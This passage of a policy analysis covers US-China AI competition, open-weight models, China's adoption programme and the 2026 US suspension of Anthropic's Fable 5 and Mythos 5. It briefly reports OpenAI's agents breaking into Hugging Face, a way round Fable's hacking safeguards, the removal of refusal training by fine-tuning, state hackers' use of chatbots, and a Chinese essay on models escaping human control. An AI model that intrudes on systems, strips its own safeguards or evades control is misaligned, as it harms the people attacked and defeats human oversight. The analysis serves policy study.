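Russia can train its own large language models, such as GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber. But sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, and some Russian developers start from Chinese models, as T-Bank did when it built its T-pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. Iran has skilled engineers but far less compute than Russia, and North Korea has even less. None of the three is known to have a model near the frontier.

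Russia, Iran and North Korea gain more from models made by others than from their own. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-emergency team described malware that relied on a Qwen model, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian military intelligence group. Google reported the same year that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state-backed hackers it had identified. North Korean operatives have used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, according to Anthropic, and their wages help fund the regime.

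North Korea may gain the most from cheap hacking. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That sum would pay for millions of AI attack attempts at the costs AISI has measured, and North Korea needs only a few to succeed.

An American lead over China doesn't keep Russia, Iran and North Korea equally far behind, because they can download the best open-weight model and need only enough chips to run it. If Chinese laboratories keep their best models to themselves, these three countries will have to rely on older models, stolen weights or illegal access to closed models. Washington and Beijing may therefore share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models closed, even while they compete to build them.

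## Adoption at home and in world markets

An economy, unlike an intelligence agency, gains from AI only when many companies, hospitals and factories use it. A country whose best models are a few months behind could therefore gain more than the leader by using AI more widely. China's government has made widespread use of AI an official goal, although there is little evidence yet of how much its economy has gained.

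### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distinguishes a country's ability to produce breakthroughs first (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them through the economy (diffusion capacity). In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that diffusion capacity can be the better guide to long-term growth. He cited an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for 93% of rich countries' growth in total factor productivity, the output they get from given amounts of labour and capital.

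One of Ding's historical cases is how the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy around 1900. Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, but in Ding's account America gained more from machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and standardised parts such as screws, so methods moved easily between industries. His opposite case is the Soviet Union, which foreign analysts overestimated because they looked at its inventions and not at how widely its economy used them.

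A short lead in inventing a technology may matter little if a rival spreads it faster. Suppose, hypothetically, that a technology spreads at a steady rate and takes 20 years to reach every company in the country that invented it. A rival country gets it six months later but needs only 15 years to spread it to all its companies. After *t* years, the technology has reached *t*/20 of the inventor's companies and (*t* − 0.5)/15 of the rival's. The rival catches up after two years, and after ten it has reached 63% of its companies, compared with the inventor's 50%. If the two speeds were reversed, the rival would finish five and a half years after the inventor.

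Ding thought in 2023 that China was the slower country, and that the American lead in AI should therefore last. His evidence included these comparisons:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on signs of innovation capacity, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on signs of diffusion capacity, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Companies using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
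| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

All these figures predate ChatGPT, and Ding acknowledges that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully. An analysis from the Harvard Kennedy School also treats diffusion as the decisive contest, but the conditions it lists seem to suit China well. They include local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to use robots, and a large home market.

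In 2026 Ding used the theory to dispute the forecast in Anthropic's *2028* paper that armies will put a new model's abilities into the field within weeks. In his ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor code, and their main job became designing the conditions in which agents could work well. Ding expects such changes to take much longer across a whole economy or army.

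One of his readers objected that he hardly considers the chance that AI could improve enormously by speeding up its own development. This is a serious gap in his argument, because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, might plan the reorganisation of a factory. An AI that could do an entire job would also require less reorganisation than one that helps with parts of it. But companies would still have to trust it, connect it to their records and buy enough computing time, and some would need a regulator's permission.

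### China's AI Plus programme

China's cabinet, the State Council, launched its main programme for spreading AI in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation. It sets a target of over 70% "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. To meet these targets, the State Council promises pilot bases where companies can try out AI, public funding and purchasing, and more tolerance for failed trials. It also wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

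*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of the AI industry by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the targets as vague and hard to quantify. A new phone with a built-in assistant might count towards them even if its owner never used the assistant.

The latest official results have the same problem. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a state news agency report from 1 December, AI's penetration rate in China's key industries has passed 80%. The figure comes from the state planning agency, and the report does not explain how the agency calculated it. If it means that 80% of companies use AI, and they use it for 5% of their work, AI affects only 4% of the work.

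China has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases. One in the eastern city of Jinan plans 20 demonstration projects to make industrial software easier to use and better suited to real factories. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic institute, told Xinhua that many earlier applications had not got beyond the sample stage. Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because the benefits there are easiest to measure, and warns schools and hospitals against rushing to adopt it. China clearly has an active policy of spreading AI, but these results do not show whether the policy has raised output.

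### Whether China is in a different race

In the testimony where he discussed distillation, Chan also argued that China is running several races at once. In his view, its policymakers want AI to strengthen the rest of the economy and are not aiming for AGI, so they concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines.

China's manufacturing strength matters most in robotics. Chan notes that China's Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese companies make up about 63% of the supply chain for such robots, and that doing without Chinese parts would raise the cost of Tesla's Optimus from $46,000 to $131,000. American companies remain very strong in software. Chan says that Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as leaders in driverless cars, and that Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence make the best models for controlling robots.

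Other researchers doubt that Beijing has given up on AGI. Unlike Ding, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks China is ahead in spreading AI through society. But it also thinks China has "by no means de-emphasized" the state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, and finds that the country is investing in several routes to it, not only large language models. Chan himself mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies pursuing AGI, and Rhodium Group reports that the founder of Z.AI reaffirmed this goal to employees in July 2026.

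Part of the disagreement may come from translation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, explains that translators render the same Chinese term as either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". In Chinese documents, the term means AI with broad abilities, which need not match a person's, so an official plan to develop it could support either side of the disagreement.

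Spending levels also cannot show whether China prefers its strategy or has merely adapted to its constraints, a question Luong leaves open. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years. Chinese companies might spend much more on frontier models if they had the money and could buy the chips.

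Claude Mythos has also given Beijing a new reason to care about frontier models. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, described China's position as "one-way transparency", because the United States can find flaws in Chinese software that China cannot yet see. Rhodium Group thinks Beijing had just settled for good-enough models when Mythos showed that this could be dangerous. Chan is probably right about where most of China's effort goes, but this doesn't mean Beijing would accept permanent second place.

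### Why Chinese companies release their weights

Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, according to Luong, so a Chinese developer gives up less revenue by releasing a model for free. Free models also attract users abroad, who run them on their own chips. The Chinese government approves of open-source development, which Xi Jinping endorsed at a conference in July 2026.

American pressure may have encouraged this openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per American project. The difference was greatest around chip controls. This suggests that the controls pushed Chinese developers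 towards tools that nobody could take away, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

Other developers can also keep improving a model after its release. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from a particular field, and publish the result. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had over 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions repeatedly matched or beat official models of similar size on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Picking the best of thousands exaggerates the gain, because some will score well by luck or because their makers trained them on similar questions.

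Alibaba and its American competitors can all learn from these derivative models. But Alibaba doesn't see how people use a model on their own machines, whereas OpenAI can learn from how its customers use ChatGPT. Luong expects a more valuable feedback loop in Chinese factories, where cheap open models run equipment and produce data that the companies can keep. Controls on training chips do little to interrupt this loop.

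Rhodium Group gives these download figures from Hugging Face for 2025:

| Developer | Downloads | Share of all downloads |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese developers | Over 2 billion | 41% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 1.4 billion | |
| DeepSeek | 484 million | |
| All American developers | About 1.6 billion | 31% |
| Meta | 544 million | |

Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a cloud company may download it once and serve a million people. The figures also leave out closed models, which account for most AI use worldwide. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in early 2026 that open models generated one in four tokens (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If Chinese models' share of those tokens matched their share of downloads, they would generate about a tenth of all tokens. Huang has a commercial interest in open models, because many companies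 that run them buy Nvidia's chips.

According to Jin and colleagues, Chinese models are popular among researchers and programmers in both countries, but American patents hardly ever mention them. The team suspects that lawyers and compliance staff discourage companies from naming the models, so patents probably understate their commercial use.

Low prices are a large part of Chinese models' appeal. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. Many companies now send routine work to cheap models and save expensive ones for difficult problems. Rhodium Group reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending with such measures, including using Chinese models by default, even though its developers used far more tokens.

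### What it costs to run a model like Kimi K3

A very large model is expensive to run even when its weights are free. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 18 of them, or 24 if the owner buys whole servers of eight. K3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use a different part.

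Renting 24 chips costs about $526,000 a year, assuming a rate of $2.50 per chip per hour. A company that processed 100 billion tokens a year would pay about $5 per million, but one that processed only a billion would pay $526 per million, because its chips would be idle most of the time. Most users of such models will therefore buy access from a cloud company that shares the chips among many customers. But a model with seven billion weights takes up only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight and runs on a good laptop.

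This makes open-weight models a weaker source of funding for frontier research. The cloud company gets most of the revenue, while a shortage of chips limits how many customers Chinese developers can serve themselves. Rhodium Group reports that some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. It also doubts that free models tie customers to China, since switching models is much easier than replacing hardware. Beijing would have to persuade these users to adopt Chinese applications, devices and data centres as well.

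### The American dispute over open weights

After Moonshot released K3, officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, Fortune (2026) reported. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed at first. OpenAI soon did, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

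The signatories argued that American leadership depends on a broad range of widely used models, not on a single frontier model. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they also argued that open models lower costs, let customers keep control of their data and help defenders keep up with attackers, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft.

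Anthropic is the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Both sides of the debate have money at stake, since free models compete with Anthropic's models and increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

The security concern is real regardless of who raises it. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by training the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less compute than the original training. Retraining also has good uses. The American company Perplexity, for example, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

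The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", partly because modified versions are hard to trace. But safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards. According to Rhodium Group, Hugging Face then used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack.

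The danger of releasing an open model depends on what people can already download. Another model as good as GLM-5.2 adds little risk, but the first with a dangerous new ability could add a great deal. A ban on American open weights would not remove Chinese ones from the internet, and a ban on Chinese models would stop law-abiding companies more effectively than criminals. The risk is therefore a better argument for testing the most capable models before release than for a general ban by one country.

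### Exporting American AI

The United States also wants the rest of the world to use its technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages that combine American chips, data services, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with financing and diplomacy. The government hopes a country that buys the whole package will be less likely to turn to Huawei or Alibaba later.

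The programme has yet to show a clear effect on sales. American companies were already selling chips, cloud services and models around the world, and the best-known agreements for large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia date from May 2025, before the order. A fair test would be whether customers who had planned to buy from China changed their minds because of the programme.

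Other US policies may make the packages harder to sell. The November 2026 chip rule, for example, affects sales to Indonesia and Brazil, both large potential markets. Rhodium Group also reports that the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch strengthened calls abroad for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a foreign government or company cannot switch off. Models run from downloaded weights offer that protection, whichever country they come from.

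Ding doubts that purely American or purely Chinese packages make much sense. Perplexity, for example, has let its subscribers use Kimi K2.5. A bank in Brazil might run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud. China would gain a user, but most of the money would go to the United States. The bank would benefit from both countries' work, and Brazil's productivity could rise even though Brazil built neither the model nor the chips.

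### Tests of the theory

The United States has the best models, but they have not yet transformed its economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

The figure doesn't rule out an effect from AI. If AI saved a fifth of the time on tasks that take up 5% of all working hours, output per hour would rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that would be a third of a percentage point a year, which could easily be hidden by other influences. Companies may also lose time at first while they reorganise, as OpenAI's engineers did.

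Diffusion theory predicts slow growth, but growth would also be slow if the models were less useful than their makers believe. Comparing similar companies could help distinguish the two explanations. If those that reorganised around AI several years ago pull clearly ahead, slow adoption is probably holding back the rest. Otherwise, the models' limited usefulness is more likely to be the cause. China's 80% penetration rate can't be used for this comparison because it doesn't measure output.

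Ding's theory fits hacking less well, because an intelligence agency with one excellent model, enough chips and a few hundred specialists can attack a rival even if no one else in the country uses AI. The same applies to AI research, since a laboratory can use a new model in its own work before selling it. Ding's theory concerns economic growth, and he told the Senate that assessments of military power may be right to give innovation more weight. But he also pointed out that an army can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its units.

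These cases suggest the following division:

| Kind of power | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a rival's software flaws | The best model, chips and a small expert team |
| Breaking encryption | The best model, chips and mathematicians |
| Speeding up AI research | The best model and chips inside a few laboratories |
| Protecting a country's networks | Adoption of fixes and tools by many organisations |
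| Everyday military effectiveness | Adoption throughout the armed forces |
| Economic growth | Adoption by businesses and public services |
| Influence over the technology other countries use | Price, reliability and foreign adoption |

A six-month lead can be decisive for the first three kinds of power, at least for a while. For economic growth, even a modest difference in how fast companies adopt AI could outweigh that lead within a few years. The claim that a lead in models becomes national power is therefore strongest for espionage and research and weakest for prosperity. A government that cared mainly about prosperity would gain more from training workers and helping small businesses adopt AI than from extending its lead by a few months.

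## How Washington and Beijing view and govern frontier models

President Trump describes frontier AI as a contest that America must win, while Chinese leaders describe it as a technology to develop quickly and keep under control. Both governments act less consistently than these descriptions suggest. In June 2026 the Trump administration caused Anthropic to withdraw its two best models three days after their launch. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival, but Chinese officials are not known to have told any laboratory to slow down.

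### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The Trump administration set out its approach in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of the plan's roughly 90 measures aimed to help American companies build faster, for example by removing regulations and speeding up permits for data centres. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and exports of American AI to allies. It acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how frontier models work, and called for research on controlling the models and for CAISI to test them for national security risks. But it treated these dangers as problems to solve during the race rather than reasons to slow it.

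In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", and he argued that winning would help address the risks.

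Trump repeated the slogan at the United Nations on 22 September, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* that he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in, and rejected global control of it.

The slogan does not define winning. If it means having the largest share of the world market, a country that wins this year can later lose its lead. If it means building AI powerful enough to dominate every rival, the first country to do so might win for good, and the danger of losing control of such a system would matter far more than Trump suggested. His remarks fit the first meaning better, since he seldom describes what AI beyond human ability would do.

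### The renaming order

On 29 September 2026, the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* made the new name "super intelligence" (SI) official. Federal agencies must use "SI" in letters, reports and websites, but they need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The order does not change what the law covers. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and any changes to existing laws.

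Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department page. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would use "SI" only for models near or above the high bar the word used to imply.

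The confusion could affect legislation. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If the ban used the order's definition, which covers every kind of AI, it would also prohibit tools such as spam filters.

The order also reveals little about what the administration expects. Officials justified the new name by saying that today's systems already do much more than imitate human intelligence. By that definition, super intelligence already exists, so there is no need to predict it or prepare for it. Trump was slightly more cautious on 4 December, when he said that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

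### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the administration took a new model's dangers much more seriously than the president's speeches suggested. On 2 June Trump signed an order that invited, but did not require, developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

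Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even a check that stopped 99% of foreigners would have let two million through if 200 million had tried to get access.

A US official told reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

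The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

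Anthropic later published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied China nothing it didn't already have. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its models back on sale, but other researchers could repeat the tests. The government, by contrast, did not explain in the letter what it was afraid of.

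Some people suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the measures against the company seemed designed to punish it rather than address a real security concern, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But later that month the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Hostility may still help explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request like OpenAI's.

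### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. The Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes, but never before to control access to a frontier model.

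The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also applied to doctors in Britain and students from Canada. The department also cited its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits a new AI model better than the military-intelligence rule does.

It is less clear that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the customer receives only an answer. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But in 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology was not enough on its own, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

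The government could reply that people with access to a model can slowly acquire its technology through distillation. But the same rules don't count giving a foreigner finished software as a release, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Another justification Rozenshtein suggests is that some answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

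The episode did not settle the question. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court.

### What happened to allied users

The order made no exception for allies. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also cut off people in partner countries using the models to defend computer networks.

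Nolan (2026) reports the reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Politicians in France, Finland and Germany called for European models that Washington could not switch off. This will be difficult because the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI compute, and France's Mistral, the best European developer, is behind its American competitors.

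Critics in Europe called the order a "kill switch". IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that it was aimed at Europe, since the models were just as unavailable in the United States. On this view, officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and used export controls because no better law was ready. That is plausible, but a hospital in Manchester would still have no say in the next order, which might also be a mistake.

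### How access returned

The department first relaxed the order on 26 June, in a letter from Lutnick that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The permission covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went first to American organisations, while those in allied countries had to wait for further talks.

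According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic's main concessions in return were agreeing to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for their tests. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

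The system of 2 June had therefore become less voluntary within a month. A developer may still decline to show the government a new model, but it now knows that the government can shut the model down after launch. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the result as an "ad-hoc licensing regime". The regime gives officials much of the power of a licensing law without published standards, deadlines or a right of appeal.

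### Controlling a model like a weapon or a chip

On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful for thinking about how much damage a model could do, but much less useful for thinking about how to control it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can count, but a model is a file, and a rival can train a similar one without obtaining the original. Chips are a closer comparison, although they also differ from models.

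| | Advanced chip | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign user gets | The chip, or time on it | Answers | The weights |
| Can the supplier cut off an existing user? | Only if the user rents | Yes, within hours | No |
| Main ways round a ban | Smuggling, shell companies | False accounts, resellers, distillation | Downloading a copy from elsewhere |

A government can withdraw a closed model more completely than it can withdraw any chip. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, whereas Nvidia cannot recall chips from a warehouse in Shenzhen. But Anthropic could not switch the model off for only some users. The 26 June letter avoided this problem by listing approved organisations. That works for Mythos 5, which has few customers, but not for a product that anyone with an email address can use.

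The order also had little effect on China. Chinese users already had no authorised access to Claude, so allied customers were the ones who lost access. Defenders of tougher controls can point to the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for Kimi K3, which appeared on 16 July. If the accusation is true, two more weeks without Fable 5 might have made K3 somewhat worse.

Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that no order to an American company can restrict open-weight Chinese models (interview by Chen and LaMattina in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*). In July she expected open models to match Mythos's hacking ability within nine months to a year, and said she would rather use that time to repair software. Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly caught up with Mythos 5 by December, sooner than she had expected.

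Controls on access can therefore create a delay of months at most. They are most useful when officials apply them to a model with a new ability before its release, and use the delay to fix the flaws the model can find. In June the government acted after the release, because of an ability that many older models also had.

### The dispute over a new law

Almost everyone involved in the June episode wanted Congress to write clearer rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. Earlier that month Amodei had proposed letting the government block models when outside assessors found "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism.

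*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

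An imminent catastrophe is much harder to prove than an unacceptable risk. A few minor software flaws would not count as an imminent catastrophe, so the draft would have prevented the June order if Anthropic's account of the danger is correct. But it might also prevent the government from acting against a model with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster in two years. Anthropic would benefit from the stricter test because it has billions of dollars of revenue to protect from sudden shutdowns. The test may still be right, since officials who can ban a product without evidence can also use that power to reward friends.

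Party leaders had left themselves room to compromise. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI needed "some guardrails" but that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson gave details.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely now, but doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters want any particular law.

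Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats' new power to investigate is more certain than their ability to pass laws. They can demand the evidence behind the June order and ask why the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently.

### What Chinese officials say about the risks

Xi Jinping has combined ambition with caution on AI for some time. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that it must remain safe, reliable and controllable. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he presented China as a leader in AI's global development. These remarks don't reveal whether he expects AI to surpass people. He could be using "controllable" to rule out a superintelligence that resists shutdown, but Chinese officials also use the word to rule out chatbots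 that criticise the Party and technology that depends on foreign suppliers.

China's existing rules mostly address the second kind of control. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess the chatbots' security and register them with the internet regulator, which pays close attention to political content. This system is stricter than the American one in that it is compulsory and applies before release. But it doesn't cover models that companies use only for their own research.

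The State Council put a broader AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not pass it. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That could include training and internal use, which would close an important gap. But the announcement was only a promise, and the commission also runs much of the AI Plus programme, so it has reasons to avoid rules that would slow adoption.

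### The Qiushi essay

Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published the most striking Chinese statement, an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. It said frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay's central warning was that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival.

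Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A Chinese government standards body had already listed loss of control among AI's risks in a safety framework it issued in September 2025. The warning in *Qiushi* was more prominent, because officials throughout the country read the journal to learn which ideas the leadership considers acceptable.

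The essay is easy to overinterpret. It may express the journal's view rather than a new policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress in AI. They would read the essay as a warning about rapid change, but not necessarily about machines that improve themselves without limit.

Officials may have approved the essay to make China look responsible rather than because they feared AI. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and its subject was global governance, in which China wants a larger role. The two motives can coexist, though, since a government worried about AI would also want to discuss it at a summit.

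### How much official texts reveal

A document is better evidence of a government's intentions when publishing it requires the government to give something up. Beijing gives up little by warning about human survival if Chinese laboratories carry on as before. It would give up much more by delaying a promising model, admitting foreign inspectors or diverting scarce chips to safety research. None of these steps is publicly known to have followed the essay, but only a few weeks have passed, and Chinese officials could instruct a laboratory privately.

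The same test leads to a different conclusion about Washington. Trump's speeches suggested that he would leave Fable 5 alone, but his administration took it off the market. Doing so hurt a leading American company, angered allies and weakened the administration's case for buying American AI. The administration evidently accepted this damage, at least for 18 days, because it believed the danger was real. Its actions in June are therefore better evidence of its fears than the president's remarks in September, though they are evidence that it feared foreign hackers, not that it feared machines escaping control.

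Texts can still have unintended effects. Once *Qiushi* has published a warning about human survival, a Chinese researcher can cite it in a grant application or an argument with a manager with little political risk. In Washington, civil servants may face the reverse, because the president has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". A CAISI scientist who wants to warn about superintelligence in the older sense now needs another word for it.

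### What Chinese laboratory leaders expect

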